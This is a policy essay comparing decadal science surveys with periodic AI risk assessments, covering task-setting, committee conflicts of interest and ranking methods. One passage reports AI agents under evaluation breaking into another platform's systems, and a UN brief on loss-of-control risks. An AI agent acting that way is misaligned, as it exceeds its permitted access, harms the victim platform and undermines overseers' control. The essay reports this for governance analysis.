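# What Decadal Scientific Surveys Teach About Designing Periodic AI Risk Assessments

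## What decadal surveys and standing AI risk assessments do

A decadal survey is a study, done about every ten years, in which scientists in one field agree on the questions they most want answered and on the telescopes, spacecraft and programs they would use to answer them. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the US government, run these surveys for the agencies that fund much of American research, especially NASA. The agencies and Congress then use the survey as a plan for the next decade.

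A standing AI risk assessment is a recurring report, by a body that continues from one edition to the next, on what the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI) can do and what harm could come from them. The oldest international one dates from 2024, and the people who make these reports are still working out how to choose authors, handle disagreement and keep up with the technology. Decadal survey committees have faced similar problems since 1964.

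### How a field of science sets its priorities

The first survey was the work of a single committee of eight astronomers, chaired by A. E. Whitford, which set out the need for more optical and radio telescopes on the ground. The surveys grew in scope once astronomers began to put instruments into orbit, and their reports were so well regarded that planetary scientists, solar physicists and Earth scientists adopted the format. The National Academies had completed eleven surveys by the time they reviewed the practice in *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015).

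| Year | Field | Chair or co-chairs | Committee members | Panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Astronomy | Whitford | 8 | 0 |
| 1973 | Astronomy | Greenstein | 23 | 9 |
| 1982 | Astronomy | Field | 21 | 6 |
| 1991 | Astronomy | Bahcall | 15 | 15 |
| 2001 | Astronomy | McKee and Taylor | 15 | 9 |
| 2003 | Planetary science | Belton | 15 | 6 |
| 2003 | Solar and space physics | Lanzerotti | 15 | 5 |
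| 2007 | Earth science | Anthes and Moore | 19 | 7 |
| 2010 | Astronomy | Blandford | 23 | 9 |
| 2011 | Planetary science | Squyres | 17 | 5 |
| 2013 | Solar and space physics | Baker | 19 | 3 |

The committee in the fourth column writes the official recommendations. A panel is a group of about 10 to 15 specialists who advise it on one part of the field, such as Mars or radio astronomy. Panels bring more of the profession into the survey, but their reports have no official standing.

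According to their page *Space Science Decadal Surveys*, the Academies now survey the four fields in the table plus biological and physical sciences in space. In 2015 the reviewing committee still listed surveys of biological and physical sciences in space among the imitations, along with those of ocean science, nuclear physics and aeronautics, and it did not examine how the imitations had fared. In September 2026 the Academies were working on an Earth science survey for 2028 to 2037 and a review of progress on the astronomy survey for the 2020s.

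NASA's science directorate sponsored all four of the surveys published between 2007 and 2013. The National Science Foundation has paid for astronomy surveys since they began, and the Department of Energy, the US Geological Survey and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration have helped sponsor surveys that affected their own programs. An agency that sponsors a survey also commits to linking its later work closely to it. Congress and the White House budget office read the surveys to check an agency's plans against a documented consensus of the field. Universities and foreign space agencies also plan around the rankings. Since 2001, each survey has come with an illustrated summary of under about 30 pages for congressional staff and others who won't read the full volume.

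Decadal surveys make concrete recommendations. Steven Squyres, who chaired the 2011 planetary survey, recalled its main advice in a note for the National Academies' review. His committee asked for a modest rise in research grants and for NASA to continue a line of small missions. It named five candidates for a line of mid-sized missions. It backed two large, long-delayed projects, returning samples from Mars and sending a mission to Jupiter's moon Europa, but only in cheaper forms. It also gave simple rules for changing the priorities if funding fell short.

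### The stages of a survey

A survey begins when an agency, its sponsor, asks the Academies for one. A standing committee, a permanent Academies group that follows the field between surveys, calls a meeting to outline the work. The sponsor and the Academies then negotiate a statement of task, which defines the survey's scope. The Academies appoint a chair and a survey committee of about 15 to 20 senior scientists and engineers, and work with them to choose members for panels covering different parts of the field. Soon after its first meeting, the committee invites the whole field to submit white papers, short papers that propose a question or project for the survey to consider. The panels read these, meet about three times each, and draw up ranked programs for their parts of the field. An outside contractor, usually the Aerospace Corporation in recent surveys, estimates the cost and risk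 of the large projects in an independent cost and technical evaluation (CATE). If the committee finds a project too expensive, it can shrink the project and ask for a second estimate. The committee then merges the panels' programs into one ranking for the whole discipline. It may add decision rules for changing these priorities if funding, technology or findings change. Independent reviewers check that the draft keeps to the statement of task and that evidence supports its conclusions. The committee publishes its report about two years after it started, then disbands. The standing committee monitors what the agencies do with the advice, and about five years in, a new group carries out a midterm assessment of how far they have followed it.

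Most of this description comes from a committee that the Academies appointed and NASA funded. There is little reason to doubt its account of the order of the steps. But the committee also judged the surveys favorably. It concluded that no survey had encountered a major problem that significantly compromised its work, and that conclusion needs support from people outside the process.

### The AI assessments that exist

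The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared base of evidence on advanced AI. As host, the UK government (2025) commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the work and agreed to provide the secretariat until the report has a suitable long-term home. It was still providing the secretariat in 2026, with staff from the UK AI Security Institute working alongside staff from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. An interim edition came out in 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Since October 2025 the team has also issued shorter Key Updates. Bengio wrote in the foreword to the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that the field moves too quickly for one publication a year.

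More than 30 people write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 100 experts contribute to it. The writers have full discretion over the content, and the chair bears final responsibility. An Expert Advisory Panel, with nominees from more than 30 countries and intergovernmental organizations, comments on drafts in an advisory role. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, nations choose their own nominees, and the panel meets at least twice while each report is in preparation. Developers, the companies that train frontier models, take part as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2026. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. For the second edition, the team narrowed the subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities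 and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations body.

That body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also covers a yearly intergovernmental meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose their conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. Their current term runs to February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information center in Washington. The Secretary-General recommended the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, as Euronews (2026) reported in *UN creates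 first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The US delegate, quoted in the Inquirer, objected to a selection process she called nontransparent and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies open to authoritarian influence.

The panel released its first output, a *Preliminary Report* (2026), on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva. The report covers benefits as well as risks in seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety. The panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, in time for the second Dialogue in New York that May. In between, it can issue thematic briefs, and it announced the first on 21 September 2026 in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The brief examines an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation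 at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably keep such agents under control. A firm judgment on a recent event is closer to what a government needs in a crisis than a yearly review of the literature.

Still, the panel may not tell governments what to do, because the General Assembly asked it for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive." The Assembly also excluded military uses of AI from its scope. The panel is intended to be a standing body, but its future isn't secure. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at a review in its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

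The two international assessments have separate sponsors, but some of the same people work on both. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the safety report. The UN panel also cites the safety report when it says that policymakers must either act before the evidence is in or wait until it may be too late. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent assessments would be.

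A national AI institute belongs to a government, which commissions and pays for its work, and its staff can test models themselves instead of relying on published research. The UK's AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, built a testing tool called Inspect, which it offers to outside researchers, and publishes its own *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The distinctive contribution of these institutes is measurement. The contractor who estimates costs for a decadal survey has a similar role, but works for the survey committee, while an institute answers to its ministers.

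### The climate panel as a model, and what surveys add

Most people who proposed an international assessment of AI had the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 to review published climate research, under the rule that its reports should inform policy without prescribing it. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called in the Financial Times for an AI equivalent. The AI Safety Institute described the 2024 interim safety report as inspired by the IPCC, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Publication of the International Scientific Report*, relayed the remark that it was "the closest thing we've got to an IPCC report for AI". The General Assembly set nearly the same rule for its own AI panel as the IPCC follows.

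Governments find it harder to dismiss an assessment's science when they have nominated its experts or elected its members. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, makes this case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). He argues that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that they lose their authority when the two fall out of balance.

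The IPCC model does not rank actions by priority. For example, the UN panel's *Preliminary Report* counts over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding law to voluntary company commitments, and finds that hardly anyone measures whether they work. The panel stopped there, as its mandate required. A survey committee with the same list would have had to say which instruments should be funded first, which can wait, and which to drop if the budget shrinks. In the statement of task for the 2013 solar and space physics survey, the sponsors required the committee to recommend a program within expected budgets and address the choices that a range of budgets would force.

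Decadal surveys also have a midterm assessment. When a survey gives a named agency a ranked list of recommendations, a later reviewer can check whether the agency followed it. When a report has findings but no recommendations, the reviewer can only ask whether anyone took notice. The General Assembly provided for the UN panel to brief it up to twice a year and for a decision on the panel's future, but not for a review of what governments do with the findings.

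NASA's division directors liked the idea of a survey that ranks the science without ranking actions. NASA asked the committee behind the National Academies' 2015 review to consider splitting the survey into a report on scientific goals and, after a period of discussion with the agency, a second report on missions. The committee rejected ranking science separately from the means of carrying it out because it thought this would derail the search for consensus. This is an argument against stopping at the science, as the AI assessments do, but a survey can rank actions only because a few agencies with known budgets have asked it to. The UN panel writes for 193 governments that share no budget for AI safety and agree on few of its aims. A single government's institute, or a group of governments willing to pool funds, would be a more likely customer for a ranking.

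### Where the comparison breaks down

A decadal survey committee ranks projects that are all worthwhile. If it ranks the wrong telescope first, the field loses time and some discoveries come later or not at all. Errors in a hazard assessment can be grave in either direction. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. The evidence is often inconclusive. The UN panel reports, for instance, that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but it cannot say how large the resulting risk of a deliberate pandemic is. Some decadal surveys do cover hazards. The 2007 Earth science survey had a panel on earthquakes and other dangers of the solid Earth, and the solar physicists advise on storms in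 space that can knock out satellites and power grids. But these committees decide what to observe, and nobody asks them to estimate how likely a catastrophe is or to judge whether a company should stop what it is doing.

Surveys also draw on a shared interest that the AI field lacks. When planetary science faced deep cuts around the release of the 2011 survey, its scientists rallied behind the document and, with support in Congress, won some of the money back. Squyres concluded that a field gains by speaking "with one clear and forceful voice". A planetary scientist whose own mission came fourth still has reason to defend the list, since a larger budget may reach the fourth item. AI researchers, developers and critics would get no comparable benefit from agreeing on a statement of risk, and some of them would lose by it.

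The sponsors also differ. NASA asks for its surveys, pays for them and expects to act on them. The United States, the government with the most power over frontier AI, has largely stayed out of the international assessments. The *Preliminary Report* estimates that the country has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, compared with China's 15%. Yet it voted against the UN panel, and Bengio and colleagues list 32 countries and organizations that nominated advisers to the 2026 safety report, including China but not the United States. Two Americans sit on the UN panel, but as individuals.

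Developers are an even harder case. Interested parties also supply much of the evidence in a decadal survey, and scientists who champion a mission tend to think well of it. But scientists must disclose their projects to get them funded, so competition for funding brings information out. A developer that has found a dangerous capability in an unreleased model may face regulation, delay or embarrassment if it tells an assessor, and can often keep quiet without losing anything. Outsiders cannot easily discover the capability themselves. The UN panel notes that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models, and that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess these models.

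The two fields also move at different paces. NASA launched the first mission recommended by the 2007 Earth science survey in January 2015, eight years later. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

AI risk assessments can still borrow from the decadal survey, but they can't copy it whole. Each mechanism is worth borrowing only if the conditions it relies on hold for AI risk. The midterm assessment, for example, relies on recommendations specific enough to check, an agency that has accepted them as its responsibility, and a public record of what the agency did. The international AI assessments lack the first two, and the third is patchy. A mechanism that is unsuitable now may become suitable later, because legislators created some of the conditions behind the surveys. Congress ordered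 the midterm reviews in a 2005 NASA law and required independent cost estimates in another in 2008, when astronomers had already been writing surveys for more than forty years.

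## Who sets the question and who sits on the committee

In 1997 Congress also wrote rules on who may sit on an Academies committee. The rules are meant to prevent capture, in which people with a stake in an assessment's result steer it. But an interested party can steer a survey before the committee has any members, by influencing the statement of task.

### How the statement of task narrows the answer

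After the standing committee's planning meeting, the sponsor drafts the statement and trades versions with the Academies until both are satisfied. In the past, they have also consulted leading scientists and the White House offices for budget and science policy. The National Academies' 2015 review found that these talks typically take as much as a year. The survey's chair has no say in the first draft, because the Academies can't appoint a chair until they have formally begun the survey.

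The finished statement of task separates the activities that the committee may rank from those it must treat as already under way. The Academies also use it to balance the committee's expertise. At the end, outside reviewers check the draft against the statement, without second-guessing the committee's judgment or being asked to question the task itself. The space scientist Charles Kennel summed up the result: "everybody will get what they asked for, like it or not."

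A single clause in the sponsor's instructions can change a ranking. The sponsors of the 2010 astronomy survey told the committee to re-rank projects that earlier surveys had recommended but nobody had built, so those projects had to compete with new ones instead of keeping their earlier priority. More recently, NASA asked the National Academies to find the best places on the Moon for short human visits, excluding the poles. The committee recommended four sites in October 2026, according to the project page for *Key Non-Polar Destinations Across the Moon to Address Decadal-level Science Objectives*. Someone who saw only the list of four could mistake it for a ranking of sites across the whole Moon.

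The Earth science survey for 2028 to 2037 shows how much a sponsor can settle in advance. The project page, the National Academies' *Decadal Survey for Earth Science and Applications from Space 2028-2037 (ESAS 2028)*, promises an "innovative, fiscally realistic path" through the decade's priorities. The statement of task and a companion document, the National Academies' *Study Approach*, set out the limits on that path. NASA is the only sponsor, and the committee must write its guidance specifically for NASA's Earth science portfolio. It may consider what other federal agencies and commercial satellite companies are doing, but it may not make recommendations for the other agencies. If the committee decided that a gap in the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's weather satellites mattered more than anything NASA could fly, it could describe the gap but not recommend filling it.

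The committee must also sort missions into classes by cost. Most of the portfolio is to consist of cost-capped missions that teams compete to build, with "some flexibility for larger transformational investments." These instructions closely follow the sponsor's plan. Karen St. Germain, who directs NASA's Earth Science Division, set out that plan in her March slides, *Decadal Reflections* (2026). She proposed one class of missions costing $35 million to $250 million and another reaching $500 million. A more expensive mission would have to offer transformational science that smaller spacecraft could not achieve. Under her scheme, the committee would have to justify choosing one expensive satellite over cheaper ones, but not the reverse.

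St. Germain had good reasons. The missions that followed the previous survey together cost more than NASA could afford, and nobody had made formal independent cost estimates for concepts under $500 million. The National Academies had already told that survey's committee to keep mission costs down and make the most of competition. Still, NASA, which will spend the money, had largely settled what sort of program the committee could recommend before anyone had compared proposals. The main protection for outsiders is that the Academies posted the task, the companion document and St. Germain's slides, so anyone can see which limits came from NASA.

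A sponsor can also raise an option without dictating the answer, as NASA did when it asked the 2015 committee to consider splitting surveys into two reports.

### How the Academies choose and check members

The 1997 rules are in Section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on outside committees that advise federal agencies. Under Section 15, now in the U.S. Code as *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, a federal agency may not use advice from an Academies committee unless the Academies followed the rules in producing it.

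For the Earth survey, the National Academies began with an open call for names, seeking about 90 volunteers for the survey committee and its panels. Candidates disclose their interests to the Academies in confidence. According to the disclosure form, current policy requires members to be "free of financial conflicts of interest with rare exception" and "transparent about their relevant relationships" and publications. The policy also restricts members' ties to the sponsor (National Academy of Medicine, 2023).

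The Academies then publish the proposed members' names and short biographies and take public comments for 20 days. When they added two people to the Earth committee on 13 November 2026, they opened a new comment period that ran until 3 December. All appointments stay provisional until the committee discusses its own balance and conflicts of interest in a closed session at its first meeting and the Academies consider what they have learned.

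Section 15 gives the Academies wide discretion over who serves on a committee. Membership must be "fairly balanced," but the Academies decide what counts as balance. A person with a relevant conflict of interest may serve if the Academies disclose the conflict promptly and publicly and determine that it is unavoidable, presumably because nobody without a conflict has the same expertise.

The National Academies' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes an extra rule for the Earth survey. Neither the first author of a proposed mission nor anyone with a leading role in developing a mission concept for NASA may serve on the survey committee or on any panel that might evaluate that mission. A proposal's other authors may serve if they don't lead the mission's development.

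Once the work begins, no agency may manage or control the committee. Sponsors and other outsiders present evidence, normally in open meetings, but the members deliberate in private. The Academies publish only a brief summary of who attended these private sessions and what they discussed. A drawback of this independence is that the committee can't discuss its main recommendations with the sponsor for several months after settling on them. Federal rules also stop agencies from sharing budget plans before the president releases them, so a committee may be planning for a budget it can't ask about.

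Before release, the Academies send the draft to outside reviewers and withhold their names until publication. Twelve people reviewed the 2015 report on the surveys. Four of them were close to the work because they sat on the Space Studies Board, the Academies unit that had proposed the study. Two other people made sure that the committee considered every comment. The reviewers did not see the final draft, and the Academies did not ask them to endorse it. Their comments remain confidential, so readers can't tell which objections the committee accepted.

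### What the rules missed

All of this depends on candidates disclosing their ties and on the Academies acting on what they learn. The Academies' May 2016 report on genetically engineered crops stated that its 20-member committee had identified no conflicts of interest among its members. Sheldon Krimsky, a professor at Tufts University, and Tim Schwab, who worked for the advocacy group Food & Water Watch, checked this claim in *Conflicts of interest among committee members* (2017). They searched journal disclosures, online biographies, news reports and patent records for the years 2012 to 2016. They looked for patents on engineered crops and for ties to companies with a stake in those crops, including shares, advisory posts, research funding, jobs and consulting work.

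They found ten conflicts of interest among six of the 20 members. Five members had research funding from companies, and five had patents or patent applications. The Academies' report disclosed none of the ten conflicts, all of which involved companies that profit from the technology.

Some of these conflicts are weaker than the count suggests. One member's patents, for instance, belonged to a foundation that manages inventions for the University of Wisconsin. Krimsky and Schwab used stricter criteria than the Academies, which ignored shareholdings of $10,000 or less and most ties that had ended. Even so, Krimsky and Schwab judged that five of the six would appear to meet the Academies' own definition of a conflict. They may also have undercounted, since they could not see members' investments or most universities' grant records. They did not show that any member's ties biased a conclusion.

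Their most troubling finding is that the six members with conflicts supplied all of the committee's knowledge of plant biotechnology, molecular biology, plant breeding, weed science and food science. The Academies might well have judged those conflicts unavoidable, and under Section 15 all six could then have served if the Academies had publicly disclosed them.

The Academies stood by the report. Their spokesman, William Kearney, described a review of the conflict policy as routine, according to BioEdge. The policy dated from 2003, and in 2017 the Academies also agreed to start noting members' potential conflicts in published reports, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. They updated the policy in 2021. The watchdog group POGO found that, on a committee on discarded drugs, the Academies had used the exception for unavoidable conflicts as intended for two members, disclosing their conflicts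 and letting them serve. But the Academies had not disclosed seven other members' ties to the drug industry, and one of the seven was charging Merck $875 an hour as an expert witness while he served.

In the opioid case, the National Academy of Sciences itself accepted roughly $19 million between 2000 and 2017 from members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. Steinbrook (2023), writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, noted that some of the money arrived while the National Academy of Medicine was advising the government on opioids. Committee members' ties to drugmakers also raised questions. According to BioEdge, a 2014 newspaper investigation of a 2011 report on chronic pain found that 9 of the 19 authors had current or recent connections to makers of narcotic painkillers. Senator Ron Wyden singled out another panel, formed in 2016,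 over some members' links to Purdue. That panel went ahead after the Academies replaced four members, according to Artdaily's *National Academies members demand answers about Sacklers donations*.

The National Academies' *Statement on New York Times Article Regarding Sackler Family Donations to NAS* (2023) says that the Academies never used Sackler money for an advisory study on opioids, that they listed the donations in annual reports, and that their council froze the funds in 2019. The National Academy of Medicine added that it had never received Sackler money, that the National Institutes of Health had paid for the whole 2011 study, and that the study's authors had no conflicts of interest under the guidelines of the time.

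These replies are convincing about where the money went, but they don't explain how the guidelines could clear a committee on which nearly half the members had connections to painkiller makers. A donor can also have some influence over an institution without paying for a study. More than 75 members of the Academies, eight of them Nobel laureates, signed a letter asking how the institution vetted its committees, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Members press National Academies on Sackler donations*. The Academy later asked a Washington court to let it use the funds for other purposes, according to The Culture Newspaper's *National Sciences Academy Asks Court to Strip Sackler Name From Endowment*.

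Section 15 covers the interests of committee members but not gifts to the institution. Krimsky and Schwab recommended that each report disclose any money the Academies had received from companies that could benefit from its findings in the previous three years. They also wanted a separate body to vet members, preferably with help from the public, because colleagues at a first meeting may be reluctant to challenge one another's fitness to serve.

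### When the members come from the field that benefits

In a decadal survey, nearly every scientist on the committee has an interest in the result, because they come from the field that will receive the money. Other National Academies committees have drawn complaints about this kind of interest. When the Academies proposed 13 people to examine the need for monkeys and other primates in medical research, the Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* objected that 10 of them had used animals in their own research.

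A survey could hardly do without such people, and rivalry among them is a partial safeguard. A Mars specialist who oversells a Mars mission has to persuade colleagues who would prefer a mission to Venus. Those colleagues know enough to find weaknesses in the case and have a reason to look for them, because both missions would draw on the same budget.

Rivalry doesn't check interests that the whole field shares, and every astronomer gains from a bigger astronomy budget. All but a few surveys have recommended more than agencies could carry out in a decade, and committees have been reluctant to plan for the worst-case budget "for fear they will be given it," as the National Academies wrote in 2015. Only someone outside the field can correct for this. That makes NASA's insistence on cost caps easier to defend, because the sponsor's interest in limiting spending offsets the field's interest in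 a bigger budget.

The 2015 review had a similar weakness. Its 14 members included Roger Blandford and Daniel Baker, who had each chaired one of the four surveys it examined, and David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, the contractor that estimates costs for the surveys. Their knowledge was valuable, but a committee with these members unsurprisingly found little dissatisfaction with the process.

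The current Earth survey draws on a wider group. Steve Nerem, a professor at the University of Colorado, co-chairs the committee, which also includes leaders from industry and nonprofits, according to CU Boulder. People who use satellite data outside science can ask whether a measurement that researchers want is useful to anyone else. But a member from a satellite company might also hope to sell spacecraft or data to NASA, and rivalry between climate scientists and geologists would not offset that interest.

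### Who sets the question for AI

AI assessments also have statements of task, under other names. The General Assembly excluded military uses from the UN panel's scope, so the panel can't assess a military system however dangerous it is, whereas the International AI Safety Report narrowed its own subject. Where governments ask developers to assess themselves, the developer more or less writes its own statement of task, and a developer that chooses both the hazards and the method has already decided much of the result. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit all call for assessments of systemic risk but largely leave the method undefined.

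Leaving a subject out of an AI risk assessment is also riskier than leaving one out of a space science survey. When a sponsor excludes planets around other stars, everyone knows roughly what is missing. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify in advance how a system might fail, but Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI, which works in open-ended settings. Hazards also cross the boundaries that sponsors draw, since a model that can break into computer networks has the same skill whether a criminal or an army is using it.

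The 2011 planetary survey suggests how a panel can handle topics its sponsors exclude. Its sponsors had ruled out work to detect and study planets around other stars because the astronomers were covering it. The committee ranked no such projects but still discussed those planets where they helped explain the solar system. An AI panel should also be free to describe a serious hazard outside its scope, while stating plainly that it has not assessed that hazard.

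### Experts who depend on developers

An AI assessment needs authors who understand frontier models, and many people with that knowledge have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Others rely on developers for grants, computing power, data or early access to models. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules cover shares and salaries well, but they deal less well with reliance on developers for access.

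Krimsky and Schwab counted research supplies from a company as a conflict but exempted donated seeds. Access to a model is something like donated seeds for an AI researcher, but it should not be exempt, because a developer can withdraw access or computing credits after an unwelcome paper, and a researcher who expects this may soften the paper. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which applies to the boards that oversee studies but not to study committees, exempts research support awarded on merit with no restrictions on the research or its publication. That exemption makes sense for most grants, but it is less reassuring when the researcher's next project needs the same company's unreleased model.

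Rival interests offset one another less in AI risk assessment than in a decadal survey. A developer and a safety researcher whose funding depends on concern about AI have reason to dispute each other's claims about how large the risks are. Developers also compete, and each would like an assessor to find fault with another's model. But they don't see one another's internal tests, whereas rivals in a survey all read the same proposals. Developers share an interest in avoiding costly rules, although the largest may welcome rules that smaller firms can't afford. The public bears much of the risk and has no natural representative among the experts.

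Governments also have stakes. A country with a leading developer gains tax revenue and influence from it, and may prefer an assessment that is mild on its own companies and harsh on foreign rivals. A country without a developer may care more about access to the technology than about a candid account of its dangers.

### Choosing and vetting the AI panels

The UN panel's limit of two members per nationality or affiliation guards against domination by one country or organization. Section 15 excludes people with conflicts of interest by default and requires a justification for each exception, whereas the panel's terms of reference require members to disclose conflicts but don't exclude them by default. The affiliation limit also doesn't prevent members from sharing a dependence, because ten professors from ten universities can all rely on the same developer.

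The International AI Safety Report depends more heavily on its chair, whom the British government chose. Governments pick their own nominees for its advisory panel, so nobody selects the panel as a whole for balance. The report sensibly uses developers as reviewers, who can correct factual errors without voting on the conclusions. But a company may be commenting on a passage about its own model, so readers should be able to see what changes it requested. The Academies' confidential review is a poor guide here. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' responses, and an AI assessment could do the same, with redactions for security.

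The IPCC's way of approving summaries is a less attractive model. Scientists write the full reports, but government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can object to wording that the underlying chapters don't support. Consensus approval makes it hard for governments to dismiss a summary later, but it also lets a few determined delegations keep a sentence out. In Berlin in 2014, delegates cut most of one summary's section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on that subject, complained that nearly three-quarters of the text had gone. The chapter was left intact, but few ministers read the chapters.

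If the Academies let a sponsor approve a report in this way, Section 15 would bar agencies from using it. The safety report has avoided this problem so far because its writers have the last word, and they should keep it. Most frontier developers are based in a few countries, and under the IPCC's procedure each of those countries could hold up a sentence about its own companies. Readers would also find it harder than with climate reports to recover what the delegates had removed, because much of the evidence on frontier models is not public.

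### Which rules an AI panel should adopt

Several of the Academies' rules would work for AI almost unchanged. A panel can publish its proposed members and invite comments, deliberate without sponsors or developers in the room, and name its outside reviewers. These rules don't require a shared budget or consensus in the field. The legal sanction is harder to copy internationally, because no legislature can forbid 193 governments to use a report. A single country could still pass a version of Section 15 barring its own agencies from relying on any AI assessment whose authors had not disclosed their interests.

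The disclosure rules need to be stricter than the Academies' own. Members should declare ties of any value from at least the past three years, including model access and computing credits as well as money. The declarations should be public, and a separate body should check them. The institution hosting the panel should also publish a list of its donors.

The exception for unavoidable conflicts needs the most work. On the crops committee, the members with conflicts held all the expertise in several key subjects, and an AI panel could easily face the same problem. If it admitted everyone whose knowledge was hard to replace, most of its members would be there under the exception. The Earth survey's treatment of mission proposers is a better starting point. Developers' employees could give evidence and answer questions but not serve as authors. Researchers who depend on a developer could serve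 as authors but not draft or vote on passages about that company or its models.

Strict recusal rules would leave a panel short of people if nearly everyone with the right knowledge depended on a developer. The long-term answer is to fund more experts who are independent of developers. Government institutes already employ some, and public funding for computing power would support others. They would also need access to frontier models, with a guarantee that developers could not revoke it because they disliked the findings.

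## How a survey turns hundreds of proposals into a ranking

Once a survey has its members, they ask everyone else in the field for ideas. The 2011 planetary survey received 199 white papers from more than 1,600 authors, according to the National Academies. The panels and the survey committee narrowed down the ideas, and the finished survey ranked five large missions.

### From white paper to recommended program

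A committee can limit what it asks for. The committee for the 2013 solar and space physics survey requested white papers on scientific questions and topics but not on missions. Panels can also add their own ideas or revive concepts from earlier surveys. The National Academies' 2015 review says that "equality of opportunity must be assured where equality of outcome is not," and the open invitation helps people accept the result when their proposals lose.

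Squyres's survey had five panels, each covering a type of destination, such as Mars or the giant planets. The panels drew science questions from the white papers and their own discussions, and the survey committee combined these questions across the solar system. Each panel then proposed missions that might answer them. The committee sent selected concepts to design centers, where engineers studied whether the missions were feasible. NASA paid for more than 20 of these studies. At least one panel member joined each design team as a "science champion" to argue for the mission's scientific goals. The panels used the results to rank their concepts and passed their best large and mid-size missions to the committee.

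The committee's main test was scientific return per dollar. Stephen Mackwell, who represented the planetary survey at a 2012 workshop, said the committee judged the science qualitatively and took the costs from outside estimates, according to the National Academies' *Decadal Survey Program Formulation and Opportunities for Improvement*. The test was therefore not an exact ratio. The committee also considered whether the technology was ready, whether the planets would be in the right positions for a launch by 2022, and how the missions were spread across destinations and sizes. It ranked the large missions, listed mid-size candidates without ranking them, as its statement of task required, and left the choice of small missions to NASA's competitions.

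The other recent surveys took different routes:

| Survey | White papers | What the panels sent up | What the committee did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth science, 2007 | 135 or more than 200 (accounts differ) | About 35 measurements | Packaged them into 17 missions, grouped by phase |
| Astronomy, 2010 | More than 500, counting proposals | 20 unranked questions, then ranked projects | Re-ranked the projects to form one program |
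| Planetary science, 2011 | 199 | The top large and mid-size missions from each panel | Ranked the large missions only |
| Solar and space physics, 2013 | Nearly 300 | Four mission concepts from each of three panels | Sent 6 of the 12 for cost estimates, then set overall priorities |

A panel ranks the proposals in its own part of the field, but the committee may overrule it. In 2010 the committee ranked the ground-based Large Synoptic Survey Telescope higher than the responsible panel had. Marcia Rieke, who spoke for that survey at the workshop, explained that the telescope could study dark energy in a way that complemented a space mission the committee also wanted. A panel that compares only ground-based telescopes has less reason to consider how one would complement a space mission.

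The committee can also merge proposals. In the same survey, it combined three proposals that needed the same hardware into one space telescope, the Wide-Field Infrared Survey Telescope.

### Votes, criteria and consensus

Chairs tend to describe a survey's list as a consensus. John Bahcall, who chaired the 1991 astronomy survey, presents its list in *Prioritizing Science* (1997) as the consensus view of astronomers and astrophysicists on the most important projects for the 1990s. Mackwell says the 2011 planetary committee also worked by consensus and held "few, if any, votes."

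Deciding without votes keeps members from splitting into winners and losers, but it probably relies more on the chair's judgment of what members will accept. It also leaves no vote count to show how close a decision was.

An outsider therefore has little to check. The National Academies' 2015 review lists each survey's criteria, from scientific merit to timing relative to the solar cycle, but gives no weights for combining them. It likens the task to comparing apples, oranges, plums and grapes, and says that a field's trust in its survey depends on a clear understanding of how the committee set priorities. Scientists may accept a ranking without weights when they know the committee members and took part themselves. Readers of an AI assessment would have less reason to trust it, so the assessment should publish its weights, or at least show how the ranking changes under different ones.

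### Why nobody ranked the questions alone

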